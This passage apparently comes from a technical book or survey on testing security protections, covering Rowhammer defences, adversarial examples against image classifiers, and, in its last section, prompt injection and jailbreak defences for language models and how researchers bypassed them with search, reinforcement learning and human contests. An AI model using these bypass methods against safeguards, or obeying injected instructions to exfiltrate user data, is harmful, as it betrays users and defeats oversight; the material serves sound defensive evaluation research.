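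For DDR4, the manufacturers added Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Ideally, a chip would count every row's activations, but the counters take up space and cost money, so TRR tracks only a few rows and estimates which ones are aggressors. Despite Kerckhoffs's advice, the manufacturers did not publish how TRR does this, and buyers had to take their word that it worked. Most of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues bought had a setting that marked them as able to withstand unlimited activations.

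In the static test, the experimenters ran the standard Rowhammer patterns, including one that hammers the rows on both sides of a victim row, and no bit flipped on any of the 42 modules.

They then connected modules to a programmable memory controller, which let them choose every command the chip received, and worked out how TRR picked the rows it watched. If a chip can track four rows and the attacker hammers ten, six go unnoticed. They used this idea in TRRespass, a program that tries hammering many rows in random patterns and works without information about the particular chip. It flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from all three major manufacturers, and on 5 of 13 phones. Some patterns hammered as many as 19 rows.

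An attacker can use so many aggressors because newer memory is easier to disturb. The attacker has time for about 819,000 activations between two refreshes of a row. If each aggressor needs 139,000 activations, a figure for DDR3, that is enough for only five aggressors. Frigo and colleagues saw flips after as few as 45,000 activations on newer memory with TRR disabled, which allows 18 aggressors. At 10,000, the lowest figure in a later study of DDR4, the attacker has time for more than 80.

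### Searching for better patterns

TRRespass, an attack made specifically to defeat TRR, failed on 29 of the 42 modules. Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues (2022) showed in *BLACKSMITH* that this was weak evidence for the TRR designs in those 29. They noticed that every published pattern, including the ones from TRRespass, activated all its aggressors equally often and at regular intervals. This disturbs the victims as much as possible but also makes the aggressors as easy as possible for TRR to detect.

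Jattke and colleagues estimate that an attacker who needs only 10,000 of 819,000 activations can distribute them in about 10²³⁴⁴⁷ ways. Nobody can search all of these, so the researchers first tried random patterns for six hours per module. Fully random patterns flipped bits on 15 of their 40 modules, and many-sided patterns on 14. Together with a mixture of the two, these patterns flipped bits on 20 modules.

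They then found that a pattern's success depended on the order, regularity and intensity of its accesses. Their program, Blacksmith, varies how often it hammers a pair of aggressor rows, when in the cycle it starts and how many times in a row it repeats. If a chip only samples activations at certain moments, for example, the program may find a pattern that hits unimportant rows at those moments and the real aggressors in between. Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 modules and on 16 of 19 low-power chips. The experimenters then studied one of the chips on which Blacksmith had failed and showed that different settings would work on it.

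The two studies used different sets of modules, so it is unknown whether the same 29 later failed. But Jattke and colleagues also ran the many-sided patterns on their own modules. Most modules withstood those patterns, but none of the ones that did withstood Blacksmith. The first attack had adapted to one weakness of TRR, the limited number of rows it tracks, but did not vary the timing.

DDR5 memory resisted both kinds of pattern better. In *Phoenix*, first made public in 2025, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered DDR5's newer version of TRR and found far fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit one, an attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, which earlier methods failed to do. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested, and the researchers used it to gain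 full control of an ordinary PC in as little as 109 seconds.

All 15 came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers stopped there because reverse engineering took so much work, and they warned against assuming that other makers' modules are safe. Secrecy therefore slowed the researchers down, but it also kept buyers from examining the design before the chips were in their computers. Nobody can update a memory chip, and TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes* quotes the researchers' prediction that existing modules "will remain vulnerable for many years".

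The researchers recommend refreshing memory three times as often. This stopped Phoenix on their test machines but slowed the machines by 8.4 percent. This is a static result, because they designed Phoenix for the normal refresh rate. Computer makers had already doubled the rate on older memory, and in some cases quadrupled it, and attackers got past those increases.

### Counting every row

TRR's designers relied on aggressor rows standing out from other rows, but Rowhammer attacks could work without that, just as ROP exploits could work without short gadgets. A Rowhammer attack does seem to need many activations near the victim row between two refreshes, in any order.

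A newer design, per-row activation counting (PRAC), addresses this. The chip counts the activations of every row and, when a count gets too high, alerts the computer to allow time for extra refreshes. Decoys do not help an attacker, because there is no limited list for them to fill. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC as an approved standard for future memory. DDR5 systems still lacked it at the time of Phoenix. Google helped write the standard, so it is not a neutral source.

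PRAC also depends on assumptions that need to be tested with attacks. The alert has to come before the weakest cell in the chip fails, and the number of activations needed to make a cell fail has been falling. Counting activations may also miss some of the disturbance, since Haocong Luo and colleagues showed in 2023 that holding a row open for longer flips bits with far fewer activations. An attacker might trigger alerts to slow down a shared machine. Engineers can measure these thresholds and side effects, whereas outsiders could not even state what TRR was supposed to guarantee.

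### Why use a protection that attackers can bypass?

Microsoft left CFG in Windows after it stopped paying for bypasses, and a computer is better off with TRR than without it. There is a good argument for keeping protections that can be bypassed, because attackers have limited money, time and skill. If a protection makes an exploit cost more than it will earn, a criminal will choose another target. An attacker who lacks the skill to bypass the protection has to buy a bypass or give up. If a skilled attacker needs three months to bypass it, the owner has three more months to find and fix the vulnerability. Microsoft says it builds security features into hardware to make large-scale attacks "difficult and expensive".

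How much the cost goes up depends on how often an attacker pays it. Let F be the cost of finding the first bypass, r the extra cost of using it in each further exploit, and n the number of exploits. The protection then adds an average of

F/n + r

to the cost of each exploit. Suppose F is $100,000 and r is $2,000. For an attacker who writes ten exploits, the protection adds $12,000 to each. For one who writes 500, it adds $2,200. If the first attacker publishes the bypass, everyone else pays only the $2,000. In the long run, r matters much more than F.

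For kBouncer, r was less than half a day of an expert's work. Address randomization is different because the attacker has to guess the layout again on every server, even if others have done so before, though on 32-bit machines this took only minutes. Attacking DDR4 memory became much easier after Jattke and colleagues published Blacksmith, because a free program can now search for a pattern. For the DDR5 modules from SK Hynix, the laborious reverse engineering only has to be done once, and taking over one more machine can take under two minutes.

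If a bounty helps Microsoft learn of a technique early and stop it, the attackers who developed the technique can spread its cost over fewer exploits. This works only when the protected systems can be updated. Existing chips can't be, so a bounty for TRR bypasses would help only with future chips.

Delay has the same limitation. A three-month delay helps if someone uses the time to repair the system, but it helps much less for a memory module that will stay in a server for another six years.

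The argument also leaves out what people do once they trust a protection. Some processors have a protection against Rowhammer that is separate from the one in the memory chips. Frigo and colleagues found it mostly inactive on DDR4 systems, presumably because manufacturers had advertised the memory as free of Rowhammer. A protection that attackers can bypass can leave a system less secure than before if the owner relies on it and switches off another.

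### Evidence from real attacks

Microsoft provided the best-known evidence for the cost argument in 2018, when it reported that the number of vulnerabilities in its products exploited in real attacks had fallen steadily for eight years. It credited part of the fall to mitigations such as CFG, because they make exploits harder and so more expensive to write.

Mitigations may well have contributed, but Microsoft gave no figures in that announcement, and it was assessing its own products. Over the same eight years, Windows also installed updates more reliably, browsers confined web pages more strictly, and criminals learned that they could often get in by tricking people into giving up their passwords. The count covers only exploits that someone noticed. Attackers with an expensive exploit have good reason to use it on few targets, which makes it less likely to be noticed.

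Later counts do not show a steady fall either. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts vulnerabilities in all vendors' products that attackers exploited before a fix was available. There were 63 in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. This measure differs from Microsoft's and rises when defenders get better at spotting attacks, so it does not refute the claim about mitigations. Neither series isolates the effect of mitigations.

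Evidence about single protections is more informative. According to TechRepublic, several important attacks that worked on Windows 7 failed on Windows 10 because of CFG, which Windows 7 lacked. The attackers had written those exploits for the older system, so this is evidence that CFG protected against attackers who had not yet adapted. McGarr agrees that CFG affected exploitation and adds that attackers then started to avoid it. Weston expected the same to happen with the hardware shadow stack. In one interview, he called it possibly the most important protection against memory corruption in several years and said that Microsoft already knew how to write an exploit that bypassed it and the other main protections by corrupting only data.

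Taken together, this supports a real but temporary benefit. It does not say how long the benefit lasts or how much the attacker pays.

### Measuring the cost

Anyone who claims that a protection makes attacks harder should first measure how much effort an attack takes without it. If a team needs four weeks to exploit the protected program and would have needed three and a half without the protection, the protection has added half a week. The reported result should include the team's skill and knowledge, as well as the time it spent on ideas that failed. Weston didn't say how long the red team took to break Return Flow Guard, although knowing this would help a good deal in judging the design.

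A bounty gives a rough estimate of this first cost. If someone claims $100,000 for a technique, at least one person was willing to do the work for a chance at that sum. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the protection could be strong, the rules could exclude the easiest attacks, or another buyer could have paid more.

The tester should then try the bypass on a second and third target, as Carlini and Wagner did with kBouncer, and record how long each takes. For a memory protection, these targets should include other modules of the same model and modules from other makers, because a pattern that works on one chip may fail on another.

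Finally, the tester should give the instructions or the finished program to someone less skilled who didn't help develop it, to find out whether the bypass can be shared. If that person can get past the protection in an afternoon, the protection will keep out unskilled attackers only until somebody publishes the bypass.

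## Image classifiers and adversarial examples, 2013 to 2024

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now neural networks. Their designers adjust millions of numbers until the program labels a large set of training pictures correctly, instead of writing rules for recognising a cat. In 2013 Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues showed that a very slight change to a picture can make such a network misclassify it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a photo that a network correctly labels as a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the network labels it as guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

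Researchers had published attacks on simpler classifiers, such as spam filters, since 2004. Many people still expected complex networks to be hard to attack (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*). The 2013 results disproved this. More than 8,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2018 and 2023.

Some of the people who tested the new protections came from computer security. David Wagner had helped devise mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors in 2002, and he and Carlini had got four exploits past kBouncer in 2014. In machine learning, they again found designers testing protections against attacks not designed to get around those protections.

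### Following the gradient

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photos in ten classes. Each photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. In the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each number by at most ε = 8/255, or 8 brightness levels out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

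The attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This is the loss, L, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it doesn't. If x is the picture, y its correct class, f the network and δ the change, the attacker tries to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each of the 3,072 numbers.

The gradient of the loss shows, for each number, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Designers use gradients to train a network by adjusting its internal numbers. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like this:

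1. Start with the original picture or a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 100 times, and check whether the network's answer has changed.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that such small changes are enough because networks behave largely linearly, so many tiny effects add up. Suppose that a change to any of the 3,072 numbers shifts the network's score for "cat" by 0.01 times the size of that change. If the attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, 55 times less. A network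 can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to fool.

Carlini says in the talk that the method surprised him as a security researcher, because nobody can use a gradient to find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program. Designers of image classifiers therefore had an unusually good tool for attacking their own work.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One attacker didn't know about the detector, one knew its design but had to train a copy, and one knew everything about it.

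One protection retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the examples that a strong attack had produced against the unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the protected network, and it succeeded every time. The average change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who had only a copy of the protected network, trained on different data, still succeeded 98 percent of the time.

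Another detector seemed to work because adversarial MNIST digits differed from real ones in a statistical analysis of their pixels. MNIST's makers had centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels at the edge of a real image are nearly always zero. The attacks had changed those pixels, but an attacker could leave them unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion data had a similar accidental flaw, in that packet counters distinguished hostile traffic from normal traffic.

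The hardest detector to bypass classified each picture 30 times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60 percent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, so they would have reported a fairly good detector if they had stopped there. They worked out that their choice of loss had given the gradient search little guidance. They then looked for changes that would fool many randomly reduced versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98 percent of the time.

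The attacker with full knowledge of the detectors bypassed all ten. On CIFAR-10, the altered photos were still indistinguishable from the originals, although the detector that used randomness forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large.

### Obfuscated gradients

Designers soon began testing against PGD and similar attacks, and some reported that the attacks failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine protections from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its protection would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it, but none offered a proof. Seven of the protections relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

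A protection can make the gradient useless while leaving plenty of adversarial examples within the permitted distance. For example, if the loss rises in flat steps like a staircase, the gradient on each step is zero and doesn't show which direction leads up. PGD fails because it relies on the gradient, and the tester mistakes this failure for security.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Since 0.65 has the same code, a tiny change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to classify pictures and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent, from the 50 percent under attack that the designers had reported.

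Another protection resized each picture at random and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one random version was unreliable for the next. The designers had dismissed an attack covering many more versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of versions, and accuracy dropped from 32.8 percent to 0.

A protection called PixelDefend used a second network to clean up the picture through a long series of calculations. Gradients carried back through so many steps tend to shrink to nothing or become enormous. Approximating the gradients was again enough for the attack to work, and it reduced accuracy from 46 percent to 9 percent.

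Altogether the attacks bypassed six of the seven completely. Against the seventh, Defense-GAN, the best attack succeeded on 45 percent of pictures.

Obfuscated gradients often show up in a designer's own test results. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. Attacks should also succeed more often as the permitted change grows. When each pixel can change by half its full range (ε = 0.5), an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so if the reported accuracy is better than guessing, the attack isn't working properly.

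### Adversarial training

The two remaining protections at ICLR held up to the accuracy that their designers had claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, training looks for the network settings θ that

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y),

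where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. As the network changes during training, PGD produces new examples against its current state. The network therefore trains against attacks that adapt to it, although they all use the same method.

A network trained against small changes to every pixel still classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 photos correctly at ε = 8/255 under the best attack Athalye and colleagues could find. That is modest, since an ordinary network gets about 95 percent right when nobody is attacking it. This training also gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

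Adversarial training depends on using a strong attack during training. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. But the attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding, and a better one reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

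### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

After 2018, designers took the criticism seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that designers tested almost no new protections with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen protections from recent papers at leading conferences to represent different ideas. They bypassed all thirteen, at least in part, even though almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

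The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Protection | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest values in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Combine several networks using an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Hide random pixels, then reconstruct the picture | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, checking an ordinary classifier | 30% | 11% |
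| The same detectors, used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

These attacks needed no new technical ideas. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier protection without changing it to suit their own. Others stopped the search after as few as ten steps. In its designers' tests, the error-correcting code had kept nearly 40 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5, a change large enough to turn every picture plain grey. The designers had cited the graph of these results as evidence that they were not hiding the gradient. Accuracy was that high because an unnecessary chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable.

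The most instructive failure is the set of detectors in the last two rows. Its designers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. Each class had its own detector, and the system accepted the classifier's answer only if the detector for that class agreed. The designers tested this with an attack that fooled the classifier into answering, say, "truck", and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the truck detector mattered, so the attack used much of the small change it was allowed to make to the image on raising the other detectors' scores. Tramèr and colleagues' attack targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result.

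Another attack resembled the mimicry attacks of 2002. One detector added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores shifted too much. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class and stayed stable under noise. The detector had reportedly caught 71 percent of attacks, but it caught none of these, though it did raise false alarms on some ordinary pictures.

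They could not reduce every accuracy to zero, and they had to decide when to stop attacking the protection that was left with 37 percent. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point. The protection was also simple and showed no sign of hiding its gradient. They thought a better attack was unlikely to do much more, but acknowledged that their evidence was empirical.

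### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even careful designers could attack their own defenses too weakly, so a strong attack that needed no tuning would be useful. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier and another that uses no gradients. Each runs only on the pictures for which the previous ones failed.

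AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD address two common problems. A tester using ordinary PGD must choose a step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. AutoAttack starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. Ordinary PGD can also stall on an extremely confident network because the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of AutoAttack's versions therefore uses a loss that is unaffected by multiplying all the network's scores by a constant.

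Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new protections and did not claim it was the best possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public ranking of networks based on AutoAttack. To keep the scores reliable, they excluded networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each picture. The RobustBench website states that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". It also invites adaptive attacks on the listed networks and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

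Boytsov and colleagues built a system that RobustBench would have refused under those rules. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained it very briefly, which hid the gradient to a surprising degree. Then they made three such combinations and had the system pick one at random for each query, which also defeated attacks that don't use gradients. With adversarially trained classifiers, the system scored 90.8 percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, far above anything in the ranking, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2 percent. Outside RobustBench, anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on a randomized network, and the program gives only a warning that is easy to overlook.

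### Sabre

Sabre, a protection that filters a picture before classifying it, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time. They also reported around 93 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5, and on one set of speech recordings the classifier did better under attack than without one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes bypassing four successive versions of the code.

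Sabre's designers tested the original version with an attack that replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation. Athalye and colleagues had done this for protections that lack a usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, so the approximation only weakened the attack. Carlini changed one line of code to remove it, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The designers then added a step that rounded the pixel values and whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini substituted an approximation, and accuracy again fell to 0 on a CIFAR-10 network he had trained himself. On MNIST, where this version turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21 percent of the time. But an earlier paper had reported a 13 percent success rate against that kind of rounding alone, so Sabre appeared to add no protection. The third version, which came with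 the designers' own trained network, rounded the values in a different place and had a gradient of exactly zero. When Carlini left out the rounding to search for adversarial examples and restored it to test them, accuracy was 0.

The fourth version had no rounding. When Carlini ran the supplied attack on it, accuracy rose to 100 percent. He added a minus sign to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 4 percent. He doesn't know why the gradient pointed the wrong way. In his talk, he demonstrates what appears to be the same attack, with accuracy falling from 92 percent on unaltered pictures to 5 percent under attack.

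Sabre's designers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective existing attack for each picture, and had left attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work. Their tests included AutoAttack, a standard attack, but it did not help them because the code around it gave it the wrong gradient.

### Scores in 2026 and certified guarantees

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, the newest from 2024. The best network correctly classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered photos and 75.28 percent under attack at ε = 8/255. In 2021 the leading score under attack was 66.56 percent. An attacker can still fool the best network on about a fifth of the photos it would otherwise get right, using changes that hardly affect what a person sees.

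The leading entry adds a method called *MeanSparse* (2024) to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in the network's internal values. *MeanSparse* reports an adaptive attack that was stronger than plain PGD but left much of the improvement intact. That test used a smaller network, so it does not directly support the figure of 75.28 percent.

Bunzel also found that the robust CIFAR-10 networks are an average of 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photos than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. If a company's system is rarely attacked, using a robust network could therefore lead to more mistakes overall.

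All these scores are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the network's answer for a particular picture. One of them, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would get a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

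σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is again the square root of the summed squares. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, so this guarantee covers only about a third of the change that RobustBench allows per pixel. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. The program also has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small, known chance of error.

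In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for changes of the usual size. Certificates have the advantage that hiding a gradient cannot inflate them, but they don't cover changes outside the stated limit, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the photographed object.

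## Defences of language models, 2023 to 2026

An attacker can send a language model any text, while someone attacking an image classifier usually has to keep every pixel close to its original value. Successful attacks on language models also often read like ordinary English. Testers therefore have no short definition of the inputs a protection must withstand, and no search method as dependable as PGD.

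Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim, not the attacker. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their unread email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The assistant receives the request and the emails as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably tell instructions from material they should only read. SQL injection attacks on databases exploited the same confusion. The attack matters most when the model is an agent that can send email itself.

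### Twelve protections

The twelve protections that Nasr and colleagues bypassed fall into four groups.

Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks off untrusted material with special symbols and tells the model not to obey it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse known jailbreaks.

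Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is designed to prevent jailbreaks, and the other two are designed to prevent prompt injection.

PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are filters. These are separate programs that scan a model's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret word to repeat, followed by the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably overridden the instruction, so the system rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request on the second run with a request to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the retrieved material presumably caused it.

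### Four ways to search for an attack

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them by how the protected system responds, and uses the best to propose more. Nasr and colleagues did this with gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and people.

Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image models, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. An attack has to swap whole word fragments, called tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap. GCG, the best-known gradient-based method, makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues considered such methods unreliable and used one against only one defence, RPO.

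In the reinforcement learning method, a language model wrote the attacks and was trained to produce more of the kind that scored well. It was given the methods section of the paper describing each protection. It made five attempts per session and saw the system's response after each.

One version of random search keeps a pool of partly successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them, another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the best go back into the pool. The search uses at most 800 queries. When attacking a filter, the search also has access to the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers can't see.

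The researchers allowed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each protection could fail and not how cheaply.

### Old and new success rates

Eight of the protections were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. Each attack success rate below is based on up to 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where it ran on MetaSecAlign, which is itself a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B.

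| Protection | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

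The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 percent of test cases against RPO and in all of them against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no protection.

Keeping the MELON defence secret lowered the attack's success rate. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when it was given no sign that MELON was in use, and 95 percent of the time when it was given MELON's paper and code.

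The fixed attack is a weak test even of unprotected models. GPT-5 Mini resisted it every time with no protection, yet the search succeeded against the same unprotected model in 75 percent of cases. Any protection tested on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would have got a perfect score. Running the attack on the unprotected model first, as with the PDF viewer, would have revealed the problem.

On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard lowered it to 49. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to close much of this gap but didn't test that. PIGuard also stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks, so part of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

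The trained models' failure resembles earlier results with images. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers trained models mostly on attacks prepared in advance, whereas Madry's adversarial training generated new attacks throughout training.

### The human contest

For the fourth method, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each participant typed an injection, watched the agent respond and tried again. Shorter successful injections earned more points. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not say whether a protection was in place, so the participants knew less than attackers would under a threat model based on Kerckhoffs's principle.

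People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred could try each scenario and the program got one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

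The contest also produced some very low success rates. On one setting of GPT-5 Mini, 0.3 percent of submissions worked against prompt sandwiching, compared with 0.2 percent without the protection. A designer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0.3 percent, even though participants had beaten the challenge and the protection had made no visible difference. That rate counts submissions from skilled attackers together with those from beginners and people resubmitting the same text.

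### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's tests of old and new attacks on the same models. In these tests, a conversation contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation, and succeeds only if the model sends out the private detail with a correctly formed command. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The success rate is the share of unseen test conversations in which the attacker's best text works.

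An attacker could build a highly successful attack text against the unprotected Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. Shi and colleagues then added eight protections, one at a time, and attacked each with three methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, texts tuned against the protected model did at least as well as texts made for the unprotected one. In the other eight, the texts made for the unprotected model did better. The researchers suspect that some protections made the search for effective texts harder without making the model safer, as obfuscated gradients did in image models. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

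Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. In 1,799 test prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the attacks worked 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers tuned new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best succeeded in 94.6 percent of conversations in the calendar scenario and 53.6 percent in the email scenario. The training had included the email command but not the calendar one.

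The training did help against some attackers. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of a method that adds random-looking tokens fell from 98.6 percent to zero. Google got its best result by combining the training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. This cut the 94.6 percent success rate to 6.2 percent. That figure covers one attack method in one scenario, and the same warning could stop users from sending their own passport number to a travel agent. All these attacks were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

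### JBShield

Some protections examine a model's internal values instead of its text. JBShield measures two signals, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are high. The JBShield paper reports that no attacks succeeded in some settings on Llama 3 8B, including attacks adapted to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. But strengthening the second signal does not help an attacker, because a prompt avoids being flagged if either signal is low.

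In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) mainly lowered the harmfulness signal, but also suppressed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse. Their attack succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4 percent in the best one. Against a fuller version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, it succeeded 30.7 percent of the time. The attackers could read everything inside the model, which anyone who downloads Llama can also do but a customer of a closed service can't.

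Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement, which tracks the refusal pattern at several points in the model and flags unusual combinations. They argue that a jailbreak has to suppress this pattern, and that doing so makes the prompt look different from a harmless one. Carlini and Wagner had asked designers for this kind of argument after breaking kBouncer. Derya and Sunar's best attack, designed with full knowledge of the replacement, succeeded only 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but they were attacking their own design, as JBShield's designers had done. Other researchers have already bypassed related detectors with attacks that make the model's internal values look normal.

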